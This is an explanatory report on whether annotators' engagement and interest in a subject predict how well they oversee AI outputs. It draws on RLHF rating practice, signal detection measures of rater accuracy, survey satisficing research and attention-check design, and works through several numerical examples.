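# Annotator engagement and domain interest as predictors of oversight quality

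## What do human raters do, and what counts as good oversight?

Human raters, or annotators, label, score, compare or correct the outputs of artificial intelligence systems. Some work full time for data companies, some earn a few dollars on crowdsourcing sites, and some are unpaid ordinary users who press a thumbs-down button. Developers use their judgements during training to steer a model towards outputs people prefer, and afterwards to measure how often the finished system goes wrong. In riskier settings, such as reading medical scans, a person may also check individual outputs before anyone acts on them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

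Some raters are much better at oversight than others, and one plausible reason is interest in the subject. Someone who cares about chess or liver disease may read an answer on that subject more closely, but may also have firm opinions about it. Whether interested raters make better overseers therefore depends on the rater's task, how the work is scored, and how interest is defined.

### From a rating to a model's behaviour

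After its initial training, a language model imitates the text it learned from, including the harmful and mistaken parts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method for correcting this. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, raters rank alternative outputs by some criterion, such as harmlessness. If several people ranked the same outputs, the developers then combine the rankings, for instance by majority vote. Next, they train a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score predicting how well people would like it. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but the raters' job is the same.

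Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, gives the reason for collecting comparisons at all: telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. A typical screen shows two answers side by side and a scale running from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers commonly reduce the reply to a plain win for one side. The reward model then converts the scores R of two answers into a probability:

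P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b)))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for option *a* predicts that raters will choose it 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the raters' choices.

When a comparison is recorded only as a win for one answer, the data doesn't show whether the rater thought for five minutes or five seconds. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. A rater can therefore do the job perfectly and still prefer an answer that contains a factual error. Raters' habits also affect the data, such as favoring long answers and answers that flatter the user, and the model can learn these habits.

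Other raters look for faults directly. They check claims against sources, correct drafts, or decide whether an answer breaks a particular rule. DeepMind's raters for its 2022 chatbot Sparrow had rules as specific as a ban on financial advice. This work is closer to what policymakers mean by oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its processes or outputs call for it, and measures success by how much this reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That measure is hard to apply to a single rater's work, because most harm happens later and elsewhere. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) suggests a more practical standard, that good oversight requires at least that people reliably detect errors. In this narrower sense, oversight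 quality is how well a rater separates faulty outputs from sound ones, and how free the rater's judgements are from systematic error.

### Whose judgement is it?

Even that definition assumes a standard for what is faulty. Coyne shows that developers have taken this standard from three sources, often without making clear which.

Under what Coyne calls the extension model, raters stand in for developers who cannot judge every case themselves. The clearest example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF in 2022. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", answered raters' questions about borderline cases in a chat room, and used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off for applicants. A good rater under this model predicts what the developers would have decided, and if the two disagree, the developers can overrule the rater without hesitation.

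Under the evidence model, raters tell developers things the developers could not work out alone. Expertise matters when the question is a factual one, such as whether a drug dosage is right. If the question is about other people, such as what a community finds offensive, the simplest approach is to ask a representative sample of that community. Coyne places Anthropic's early RLHF work here. The company let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, although it banned a few whose work was very poor.

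The authority model applies where reasonable people persistently disagree and nothing independent settles the matter. Coyne thinks, for example, that democratic input should guide whether a chatbot takes a stance on who won the 2020 American election or declines to answer, even though the result is a matter of fact. Raters here act as a sort of small legislature. Their verdict gives developers a reason to act because of who the raters are, so they have to be a random or representative sample of the public.

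Interest in the subject therefore cannot be a virtue in every rater. It seems to help when raters check a drug dosage, provided that it brings attention or knowledge. In a survey of community standards it is closer to a sampling error, because people who care a great deal about offensive language are unlikely to feel about it as their neighbours do. For the same reason, a self-selected panel of enthusiasts has a weak claim to set rules for everyone else. A rater standing in for the developers may do worse if they have thought hard about the subject and reached different conclusions from theirs.

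Real projects mix these roles. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, which leaves open whether they should apply company policy, their own convictions or the public's. Coyne suspects, but offers no measurements to show, that such vagueness explains some of the low agreement among raters in the field. In Coyne's view, some mixtures are coherent. Evidence and authority generally combine best, since a verdict can carry weight both because it is correct and because of who gave it. Extension and evidence usually conflict because they hold the rater to different standards, except when the developers want the model to get the facts right. A rater can then meet both standards by judging accurately. This exception probably covers most ordinary fact-checking, since few developers want raters to copy the developers' mistakes.

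### Scoring a rater when there is a right answer

Gold items are items with known correct verdicts, mixed in with a rater's ordinary work. The verdicts are known either because someone planted the faults or because an independent check established them. Gold items make it possible to count misses (the rater accepts a faulty output) and false alarms (the rater rejects a sound one). Overall accuracy combines these errors, which hides the important distinction between them. Signal detection theory is the standard tool for separating them.

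The theory assumes that each output gives the rater a certain amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty outputs tend to give more of it than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. The rater objects whenever the evidence passes some threshold. Two quantities then describe the rater: sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups in standard deviations, and the criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. With H for the share of faulty outputs that the rater flags and F for the share of sound outputs that the rater flags,

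d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A d′ of zero means that the rater cannot tell faulty from sound. A positive c means a reluctance to object, and a negative c a readiness to.

Take two raters who each check the same 100 outputs, 20 of them faulty.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
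|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs flagged, of 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Sound outputs flagged, of 80 | 8 | 24 |
| H | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.37 |
| c | 0.51 | −0.16 |
| Correct verdicts, of 100 | 84 | 72 |

The first formula gives 0.253 − (−1.282), or about 1.53, for A and 0.842 − (−0.524), or about 1.37, for B. B catches four more errors than A because B has a lower threshold for objecting, but B discriminates slightly worse. If A kept the same sensitivity but lowered its threshold to match B's 30% false-alarm rate, A would catch about 17 of the 20 faulty outputs, one more than B.

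That does not settle whom to hire. B's four extra catches come with 16 extra false alarms, so at their current thresholds B is the better choice if letting an error through does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a sound output. But *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes the threshold, or criterion, as flexible, shifting with the payoffs for hits and false alarms, so an employer might get A to catch more errors simply by explaining that misses are very harmful. The d′ gap of 0.17 could also easily vanish on another batch, because with only 20 faulty outputs, each d′ value has a standard error of roughly 0.35.

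Interested raters who catch more errors may be better at spotting them, or may just be quicker to object. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a similar ambiguity in research on vigilance, where people watch for rare events over a long stretch. Detection falls with time, and researchers have persistently read the fall as a loss of sensitivity, though a rising threshold for reporting an event would produce the same fall. Only false alarms can separate the two explanations, because they rise when sensitivity drops and fall when people grow more cautious. In many vigilance tasks, however, false alarms are so rare from the start that they have no room to fall. A finding that enthusiasts catch more errors is similarly ambiguous unless someone has also counted how often they objected to sound work.

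### Scoring a rater when there is not

To use signal detection, someone must decide which outputs are faulty, and that decision sometimes depends on values. Langer and colleagues extend the method to unfair outputs, but only after a standard of fairness has been chosen. Some questions, such as which of two condolence letters reads better, may have no such standard, and researchers then rely on agreement between raters and each rater's consistency over time.

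Raters agree only modestly on this kind of work. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) cites earlier studies in which pairs of raters agreed on 73–77% of comparisons of text summaries, 63% of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 60% for music. In the paper's own experiment, people scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies, was 0.24 for a single rater reading text. It rose to 0.74 for the average of about nine raters, near what the paper counts as good reliability.

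Even high agreement would not prove high quality. Broukhim and colleagues' raters also gave better scores to longer replies and to whichever reply came second. A shared bias like this increases agreement, and averaging over more raters does not remove it. Under Coyne's authority model, or in a survey of community standards, the spread of opinion is part of what developers are trying to learn, so low agreement is not a defect.

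Agreeing with one's own earlier judgments is a less demanding standard for raters. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people return after three days to judge the same pairs of replies with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases (68%), compared with the 50% expected by chance. Strong initial preferences held up in 74% of cases and slight ones in 59%, so a fair number of the slight preferences may have been little more than guesses. The sample was small, and the task was unusual because the replies drew on the raters' own personal details.

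*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends several checks on raters' answers. Repeating an item after an interval reveals answers that don't reflect a settled view. Rewording it reveals views that people made up on the spot, and swapping the order of the two replies reveals satisficing, the habit of giving an answer just good enough to move on. None of these checks identifies a rater who consistently judges the wrong thing. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may give consistent verdicts while disagreeing with the other.

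*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a small piece of evidence that fits this worry. Its raters scored how similar two texts were in form and in meaning, and they agreed with each other less about meaning. Yet when they scored the same pairs again, they repeated their exact score for meaning in 19 of 24 cases, against 18 for form. They also gave the expected top score to 46 of 48 pairs of identical texts, which were a check on whether they were reading. Attentive raters with slightly different ideas of what "the same meaning" is would produce this pattern, although 24 repeats are too few to rely on.

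### Interest and the things that travel with it

Engagement is the attention and effort that a rater puts into a task. Researchers usually infer it from behaviour such as time spent, scrolling, re-reading, or the answer to a planted question, but none of these is a clean measure. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, people got steadily faster as they worked through their 20 items, while their average scores hardly changed, which the paper interpreted as growing efficiency. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read two competing answers. Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, but going back and forth between the answers at least twice was more common among those who disagreed. More activity on the screen can therefore mean that a rater is diligent or that they are stuck.

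Domain interest is a lasting wish to attend to a subject for its own sake. Psychologists call this "individual" interest and distinguish it from situational interest, which *Interest and effort in learning and performance* describes as a positive state that arises while a person is dealing with a particular thing. For example, a well-written article on tax law can produce situational interest in almost anyone. *People's naïve belief about curiosity and interest* reports that researchers still lack a consensus on how to define either curiosity or interest.

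Intrinsic motivation is broader than interest. It means doing a task because the task is enjoyable or interesting in itself, and *Interest as Catalyzer* treats interest as the part of intrinsic motivation that always has a particular object. This difference matters for rating work. A person may like sorting pictures of galaxies because sorting is soothing, without being curious about galaxies, and there is no reason to expect that person to do especially well on a question about galaxies. Wanting to help science is a different motive, and it can keep volunteers at a task they find dull.

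Raters also differ in their knowledge of the subject and their stake in the verdict. It is better to measure knowledge with a test than to ask people how much they know. A stake is a personal, professional or political reason to want a particular verdict, and researchers measure it by asking about affiliations, past work and opinions. An oncologist reviewing an answer about chemotherapy may have interest, knowledge and a stake, so researchers can't tell from an accurate verdict which of the three led to it.

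Researchers usually measure interest with questionnaires, some of which also measure knowledge. The *Academic Interest Scale for Adolescents* is based on a theory that divides interest into emotion, value, knowledge and engagement. If a scale like this predicted raters' accuracy, the knowledge items might account for the whole effect. Interest in a subject can also be confused with need for cognition, a more general trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. *Need for Cognition Predicts Academic Interest Development* reports that this trait predicts later academic interest, but interest does not predict the trait.

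Observing people's choices avoids some of these problems. *More Effort, Less Fatigue* (Milyavskaya, Galla and colleagues, 2021) describes two studies, with 63 and 158 people, in which participants repeatedly chose between an easy and a difficult maths problem. Those who liked maths chose the difficult problem more often, even after controlling for how good they thought they were at it, though actual skill may still explain part of the result. In two larger studies, high-school students could switch freely between maths and games or videos. Interest was also associated with less fatigue. Another behavioural measure is voluntary continuation, which is how long people carry on when they can stop whenever they like.

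### How interest could change a judgement

There are at least four routes from interest to a rater's verdict. They leave different traces, which is what makes them worth separating.

Interested raters may put in more effort, for example by reading the whole answer, checking the arithmetic and following the link. Gaube and colleagues list attentional and motivational deficits among the reasons overseers miss relevant cues, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that overseers need sustained motivation as well as understanding and control. These are claims about what oversight requires, not measurements of how much motivation improves it. If interest works by increasing effort, interested raters should have a higher d′ on faults that anyone could find by looking, but little advantage on faults that only a specialist would recognise.

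Persistence matters more late in a rating session than at the start. *The More Interest, the Less Effort Cost Perception and Effort Avoidance* describes a series of experiments in which people did a tiring task, then one that evoked interest, pleasant feelings or little of either, and then an unrelated task for as long as they liked. Those who had done the interesting task worked longest on the final one. Because the experiments induced momentary interest and measured time, they show that such interest can keep people working, but not whether the work is good. If interest helps raters through persistence, their d′ should hold steady over a long session while other raters' d′ declines.

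Knowledge of a subject takes years to build. *From situational interest and state curiosity to personal interest* describes how curiosity, if it lasts, leads people to look for information on their own and become knowledgeable. A rater who has read about birds since childhood spots the wrong plumage at a glance and with little effort. In this case interest helps only because it led the rater to learn, so someone who was made to learn the same facts should do equally well.

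Finally, interest can affect oversight through prior commitments, since people who have cared about a question for a long time have usually taken a side on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* notes that overseers' prior beliefs, and how bad they consider errors and interventions to be, shape how they interpret what they see. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that divide decisions between people and machines, reports that overseers with existing stereotypes about a group tend either to avoid monitoring decisions about it or to confirm the stereotype. Commitments probably move the threshold in opposite directions for different outputs, without necessarily lowering d′ overall, so that the rater passes errors that favor their own side and objects to sound statements from the other. These shifts can cancel out in an overall score, which then doesn't show the bias.

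To isolate interest, a study would have to measure raters' lasting interest in several subjects, on a scale without knowledge items; their knowledge, by a test; their stake; and their need for cognition, all before the rating starts. Each rater would then judge outputs from a subject they care about and from one they don't, in random order and at the same pay. Comparing each rater's results across the two subjects controls for general diligence, which is otherwise easily mistaken for interest. The outputs would contain planted faults of equal difficulty, some visible to any careful reader and others only to someone who knows the field. Some faults would support the rater's views and others would contradict them. The researchers would count hits and false alarms separately for each kind of fault.

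The most informative raters for separating the effects of interest and knowledge would be those who have one without the other, such as professionals who know a field thoroughly but are bored by it, and enthusiasts who have only just begun. Adjusting statistically for knowledge is a weaker substitute, and it measures a different effect. If interest works by making people learn, holding knowledge constant removes a real effect of interest along with the confounding. A developer deciding whom to recruit may want to know the total effect of interest, while a psychologist may want only the part that doesn't depend on knowledge.

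Even this design could randomize only which subject a person works on and when, not their lasting interests. With 20 planted faults per subject, it would also need roughly 65 raters to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between A and B, and more than that because interest will not help everyone equally.

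## Do people answer more carefully when a topic interests them?

Survey researchers worried about bored respondents long before anyone rated chatbots. Their evidence is mostly correlational. They ask people how interested they are in a subject, usually politics, then check the same people's answers for signs of carelessness.

### Where an answer can go wrong

The main theory of careless answering comes from the psychologist Jon Krosnick, who proposed it in 1991 and reviewed the evidence for it in *Survey Research* (1999). Answering a question well takes four steps. Someone asked how satisfied they are with the local buses has to work out what the question means, search their memory for relevant experience, combine what they remember into a judgement, and pick the option that best fits it.

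Satisficing can be weak or strong. Weak satisficers go through all four steps carelessly, perhaps remembering only yesterday's late bus. Strong satisficers skip the memory search and the judgement, and choose an answer that looks defensible. They may agree with the statement, pick the middle of the scale, say "don't know", or give the same answer to every question in a grid, which researchers call straightlining.

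According to Krosnick, satisficing becomes more likely as a task gets harder, and less likely as people's ability and motivation increase. Motivation depends partly on how important the topic is to them personally, and ability on how much practice they have had at thinking about it. Interest could therefore improve answers through either motivation or ability. People who follow politics have more reason to try in a political poll, but they also find the questions easier, so a careful answer from them doesn't prove extra effort.

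Krosnick also suggested that the three factors multiply. A simple version of this would be

pressure to satisfice = difficulty / (ability × motivation)

Suppose that, in arbitrary units, a task has difficulty 1 and the person has ability 2. Doubling motivation from 1 to 2 lowers the pressure to cut corners from 0.5 to 0.25. If the difficulty is 4 and the ability is 1, the same change lowers it from 4 to 2, a drop eight times as large. On this view, motivation matters most when the task is hard and ability is low, and hardly at all when capable people do easy work. But the formula describes only this pressure, and resisting it does not guarantee accuracy. For example, a determined rater who knows no pharmacology and cannot look up the correct dose will still miss a wrong one.

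There is little support for the multiplicative form. Sturgis and Brunton-Smith (2023), in *Personality and Survey Satisficing*, cite a review in which only one in five of the studies that looked for such interactions found any. These tests may have been weak, since 59 of the 64 studies in the review that measured ability used proxies such as age or education. Roßmann, Gummer and Silber (2018), in *Mitigating Satisficing in Cognitively Demanding Grid Questions*, found more support for the theory. In two web experiments, splitting demanding grids into single questions made people take longer, but they straightlined less and gave fewer non-answers. The split also changed how much ability and motivation mattered.

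### What interest predicts

Open-ended questions are a good way to measure effort because people have to write something. Holland and Christian (2009), in *The Influence of Topic Interest and Interactive Probing on Responses*, asked such questions in web surveys, then asked respondents to elaborate on each answer. Interest in the topic affected both whether people answered and how good their answers were. The follow-up worked best on those who were already very interested, while many of the others ignored it. Prompting people to elaborate may therefore widen the gap between more and less interested respondents.

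In *Effects of Respondent and Survey Characteristics on the Response Quality*, Schmidt, Gummer and Roßmann (2020) pooled 29 German web surveys that asked 32,494 respondents to name the country's most important political problem. About 88% of the answers were interpretable, meaning that the respondent named a problem rather than answering "don't know", refusing or typing at random. People with high interest in politics gave interpretable answers 12.7 percentage points more often than people with low interest, after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics. The corresponding gap between people with high and low education was only 4.4 points. When the question came early in the survey, interested people also wrote about 23% more and took about 26% longer.

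Length and time are less reliable signs of quality, however. In the same surveys, people strongly attached to a political party wrote about 8% less than people with no attachment, but their answers were interpretable 6.2 percentage points more often. They may have already had an opinion and needed only a word or two to express it. A fast answer can likewise come from someone who made up their mind long ago.

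Sturgis and Brunton-Smith studied the shortcuts people take when answering closed questions. In a British household survey of 36,817 people, they identified the tenth of respondents who straightlined most, the tenth who said "don't know" most, and the tenth who chose the midpoint of the scale most. The table gives the odds of being in each group, compared with people who were very interested in politics. The figures are calculated from the paper's regression coefficients, which adjust for personality, cognitive ability, education, age and sex.

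| Interest in politics | Straightlining | "Don't know" | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly interested | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.6 times |
| Not very interested | 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 1.9 times |
| Not at all interested | 1.6 times | 4.9 times | 2.2 times |

Interest is by far most strongly associated with "don't know" answers, but these are also the hardest to interpret, because someone who doesn't follow the news may be answering honestly. Midpoint answers may be honest for the same reason. Straightlining is a clearer sign of carelessness, but its link with interest is modest and doesn't grow steadily as interest falls. The household survey was also mostly about health, work and family life, so an interest in politics may partly indicate a general willingness to engage with questions.

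In an online panel of about 25,000 people run for the British Election Study, the interest measured matches the survey's subject more closely. Each extra point on a scale of attention to politics went with 21% lower odds of heavy straightlining, 32% lower odds of heavy "don't know" answering and 11% lower odds of heavy midpoint use. This analysis adjusted for education but had no direct measure of cognitive ability, and none of these surveys tested what people knew about politics. Interested people showed fewer signs of carelessness, but these surveys can't establish how much of that is due to effort.

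### Opinions made up on the spot

Satisficing theory mostly assumes that people could give a real answer if they tried. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many survey answers have no opinion behind them, because people who don't want to look uninformed will say something arbitrary. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Krosnick's review lists several studies in which people gave opinions about obscure or fictitious things.

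Zaller and Feldman (1992) offer a milder explanation for why people often change their answers when asked the same question in a series of interviews. They suppose that most people answer from whatever ideas are at the top of their heads at the time. A changed answer may then reflect something the person really thinks, even if it isn't a settled position.

Interest should make non-attitudes rarer, since people who care about a subject tend to read about it and form views. Krosnick cites six studies in which interested people were less likely to say they had no opinion. The evidence that interest also makes answers more stable over time is only indirect. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones, but a rater can strongly prefer one reply to another without being interested in the subject.

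A "no opinion" option greatly reduces the number of people who give opinions about fictitious things. However, Krosnick reports that it does not make the remaining answers more reliable, and that people who choose it often express valid views if the interviewer presses them. People also choose it more often towards the end of a questionnaire. Some evidently use it to avoid thinking. A "can't tell" button on a rating screen could likewise attract raters who could have told with another minute's reading.

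### Who turns up

Interest also affects who answers. Keusch, in *The role of topic interest and topic salience*, cites a German study in which 92% of 2,000 respondents called an interesting topic an important reason for taking part in a survey. People may not know their own reasons, so experiments are more convincing. Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004), in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, offered surveys on five topics, with two levels of incentive, to five populations whose known characteristics made some topics more likely to interest them. According to Gummer, Bartholomäus and Weiß (2026), in *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics*, people were more likely to take part when the topic interested them. The 2004 experiment also tested whether money narrows this gap by drawing in people who don't care about the subject. If it does, payment makes a sample more representative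 but may also bring in people who are less inclined to answer carefully.

A shortage of bored respondents does no harm if they think the same as everyone else. Groves and colleagues, in a 2006 paper quoted in *The presentation of a web survey, nonresponse and measurement error*, explain that bias arises when whatever makes people take part is also related to their answers. For the average answer to a question,

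bias = covariance of participation and answer / average participation rate

Suppose that a fifth of the public cares strongly about offensive language, and that 70% of this group wants a certain chatbot reply banned, compared with 40% of everyone else. True support for a ban is then 46%. If 40% of the people who care agree to take part but only 20% of the others do, the people who care make up a third of the sample and measured support rises to 50%. More careful answers or a larger sample would not remove the extra four points.

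Two of Gummer and colleagues' samples suggest how much interest in a topic can differ between groups. In a panel recruited mainly from German population registers, people rated their interest in answering questions about political attitudes at 4.52 out of 7, ninth of ten topics. People recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements averaged 5.84, level with the most popular topic. Only 862 of the 45,892 people who clicked on an advertisement completed the survey. The two groups also differed in other ways, and the second had agreed to join a panel that collects data on people's online behaviour, so not all of the gap comes from interest in the topic.

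### From opinions to model outputs

Most survey questions ask about the respondent's own life or views, and no one can check the answers, so the quality measures above are substitutes for accuracy. Raters often face questions that have a right answer, and the evidence is on the screen or can be found by searching, instead of being in memory. A few survey findings come closer to this situation, and on the whole they give less support to the idea that interest improves answers.

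Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content, is the nearest equivalent to accepting a faulty output. Across seven studies, Krosnick found that an average of 22% of people agreed with both a statement and its opposite, while 10% disagreed with both. Acquiescence also affects factual questions, as people do better on true/false items when the right answer is "true". Krosnick's explanation is that people first look for reasons to agree and may tire before they look for reasons to disagree. A rater who reads a fluent answer this way would pass too many errors, which would appear as a positive criterion in a signal detection analysis.

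If interest keeps people going through the second half of that search, they should acquiesce less on subjects they care about. But the two studies that Krosnick cites found that people who considered a topic less important were no more likely to acquiesce, although people who were tired or had weaker cognitive skills were. One of the studies also found that the order of the options, which tends to lead readers to choose those near the top of a list, had no stronger effect on people who thought the topic unimportant. However, Sturgis and Brunton-Smith mention a later study in which people interested in politics acquiesced less on political questions. The results may differ because the earlier studies measured importance, which is close to what this report calls a stake, and people can have a lot at stake in a subject that bores them.

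Gummer and colleagues tested this more directly. They asked 1,101 members of a German online panel how interesting they found nine survey topics, then showed each person three survey questions and asked which topics they belonged to. Measured against the researchers' own classification, about 56% of people matched all three correctly and 7% matched none. Interest in a question's topic had no effect on whether people classified it correctly. The most educated people did better than the least educated by 16 percentage points, and people who found the whole survey very interesting did better than those who found it dull by 11 points. The second difference is ambiguous because people rated the survey after the matching task, and may have enjoyed it more if they found it easy. The task also required little knowledge of the topics, so the study doesn't rule out that interested people are better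 at spotting factual errors.

People seem to answer more carefully when they check a source. Gideon, Helppie-McFall and Hsu (2017), in *Heaping at Round Numbers on Financial Questions*, studied how often people round off when reporting amounts of money. Rounding was more common on difficult questions and among people low in ability or motivation, but less common when people consulted their records. It may be easier for a developer to give raters the source document than to find raters who care about the subject.

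Rating sessions can also last far longer than surveys. Gummer and colleagues' questionnaire took under seven minutes on average, whereas some raters work full days. *Dropouts on the Web* (Galesic, 2006) describes how interest in the topic helps get people started on a survey, while fatigue and boredom matter more as it goes on. Schmidt and colleagues predicted that answer quality would fall less among interested people later in a survey, but the data did not support this. The share of interpretable answers was about 8 percentage points lower when the question came at its latest position than at its earliest, but the gap between interested and uninterested people was about the same at both positions. Most of the 29 surveys asked the question fairly early, so this was a weak test of fatigue and offers little evidence about how raters perform in the fifth hour of a shift.

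## Can attention checks tell engaged raters from disengaged ones?

Most answers that suggest carelessness on ordinary survey questions, such as frequent "don't know" replies, can also be honest. Attention checks reduce this ambiguity because each has a known correct response. Researchers and survey vendors use several kinds, and failing each kind means something different.

### What each kind of check detects

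The simplest attention check is the instructed-response item, such as "If you read this, check 'completely disagree'" (Rettig and Blom, 2024). Researchers can place it in a grid of ordinary statements to catch people who don't read that row. An instructional manipulation check catches people who skip the instructions. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) introduced it in *Instructional manipulation checks* with what looked like an ordinary question about sports. The instructions told readers to ignore the question and click on the title instead, so anyone who ticked a sport probably hadn't read them.

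Bogus items are statements that no attentive person should agree with, such as "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns". But when Curran and Hauser (2019) had people talk through such items aloud, some gave valid reasons for the "wrong" answer. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* quotes one person who responded to "All my friends are aliens" by saying that we are all aliens if there is life elsewhere. A rater who picks at wording like this might be unusually good at finding faults.

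Checking response times doesn't require an extra question. Very fast answers are a good sign of inattention, according to Rettig and Blom, but researchers have struggled to find a cutoff that separates attentive people from inattentive ones. Repeated items can also miss inattention, because a rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either would pass the check.

Gold items come closest to measuring oversight itself because they are real outputs with known verdicts, but they are harder to interpret as a sign of attention. A rater who approves a wrong drug dosage may not have read it, or may not have known the correct dose. Faults that any careful reader would see, such as an incorrect sum, test attention better.

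A set of gold items has to be large to measure a rater's accuracy precisely. A rater whose true accuracy is 80% would usually score between 62% and 98% on a set of 20 gold items, and between 72% and 88% on a set of 100. A handful of gold items is therefore a poor basis for paying bonuses or choosing raters.

### Who fails, and what happens without them

Even well-meaning people often fail attention checks. In Oppenheimer and colleagues' first full study, 46% of 213 participants at New York University failed the check. The study tried to replicate a classic finding that people will pay more for a cold drink from a fancy resort than for the same drink from a run-down grocery store. The two versions of the question differed by only a few words. The effect did not appear in the whole sample. Participants who passed the check offered an average of $3.04 for the resort's drink and $2.05 for the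 store's. Those who failed showed no significant difference, and the variance of their answers was more than seven times as large. The effect did not differ significantly between the two groups, perhaps because the careless answers were so scattered.

*Using Instructed Response Items as Attention Checks in Web Surveys* (Gummer, Roßmann and Silber, 2021) found that people who failed instructed response items also straightlined more, rushed more and contradicted themselves more, but excluding them did not change the substantive findings. Careless answers probably do more damage when the right judgment depends on a few words. This is often true of checking a model's output, since one wrong digit can make an otherwise good answer dangerous.

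Excluding raters who fail attention checks can also skew a sample. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances found in 2014 that passing the checks was related to politically relevant characteristics, so results from those who pass may not hold for everyone else. They recommended using several checks and reporting results at different levels of attention. This matters most when developers want raters to represent a community, because a panel that began as a random sample may no longer be representative once everyone who failed has been removed.

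In their second study, Oppenheimer and colleagues tried the gentler remedy of making participants repeat the check until they passed. Of 144 participants, 50 failed at first, and 35 of those passed on the second attempt. The 50 then showed the price effect about as strongly as everyone else, offering $3.23 for the resort's drink and $2.13 for the store's. The only comparison group for judging whether repeating the check helped was people who had failed it in the first study, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison. Still, it suggests that many careless people can do a task well once something makes them read. A developer who sends raters back to a check they failed might keep more good raters than one who dismisses them.

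### How much one answer is worth

Suppose that 20% of raters are inattentive. They fail a certain check 70% of the time, while attentive raters fail it 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 raters, the results would be:

| | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Attentive | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| All raters | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a rater is inattentive, given the result:

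P(inattentive | fail) = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14 / 0.22 ≈ 64%

P(inattentive | pass) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.78 ≈ 8%

In this example, a pass is fairly good evidence that a rater is attentive, but more than a third of the people who fail are attentive too. That share depends heavily on how often attentive people fail, and a badly worded check can make them fail very often. The polling company Morning Consult tested a question that told people to choose one item from a list, then to ignore that instruction and choose two specific items. More than half failed, many of them after choosing one of the two. If half of the attentive raters in the example failed, only 26% of those who failed would be inattentive.

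Adding checks helps. With the original numbers, 92% of the raters who failed two checks would be inattentive, compared with only 3% of those who passed both. This assumes the two results are independent, which they won't be if the same confusing phrase appears in both checks. *Careless responding detection revisited* measured the chance that a set of bogus items ranks a careless person as more careless than a careful one, where 50% is guessing. The chance was 62% to 83% with three items and 89% to 98% with eight. The paper recommends at least eight, which is a lot for a short survey but not for a rater who judges hundreds of outputs a week.

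Sources disagree somewhat about whether attention checks have side effects. In an experiment by Gummer, Roßmann and Silber, seeing an instructed-response item neither improved nor worsened people's other answers. But *Data quality in online human-subjects research* cites work showing that checks change the psychological experience of taking a survey, and advises researchers to test them before using them.

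### Reading without interest

All of these calculations concern attention, which is only loosely related to interest. The best evidence linking the two comes from Oppenheimer and colleagues' preliminary test of their check, which used paper questionnaires. Of the 336 Stanford students who were considering a major or minor in psychology, 17.5% failed, compared with 28.7% of the 87 students who were not, some of whom were visiting from high schools. This is consistent with interest in a subject making people read more carefully, but students also choose degrees based on career plans and ability.

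Even if interest explained the whole difference in failure rates, the check would be a poor way to find interested people. If half of a group were interested and failed at the lower rate, and the other half failed at the higher rate, 54% of those who passed would be interested, only four percentage points more than in the whole group.

A third sample suggests why. These 57 students were not considering psychology either, but they were supervised, and only 14.0% failed. Supervision seems to have prevented failures at least as well as interest did. Pay, habit and fear of losing access to work could have the same effect. In three studies published in 2016, Hauser and Schwarz found that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, passed instructional manipulation checks more often than college students did, even when the checks were new. They had expected this because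 these workers learn from experience. An experienced worker may therefore read instructions carefully without being interested in the subject.

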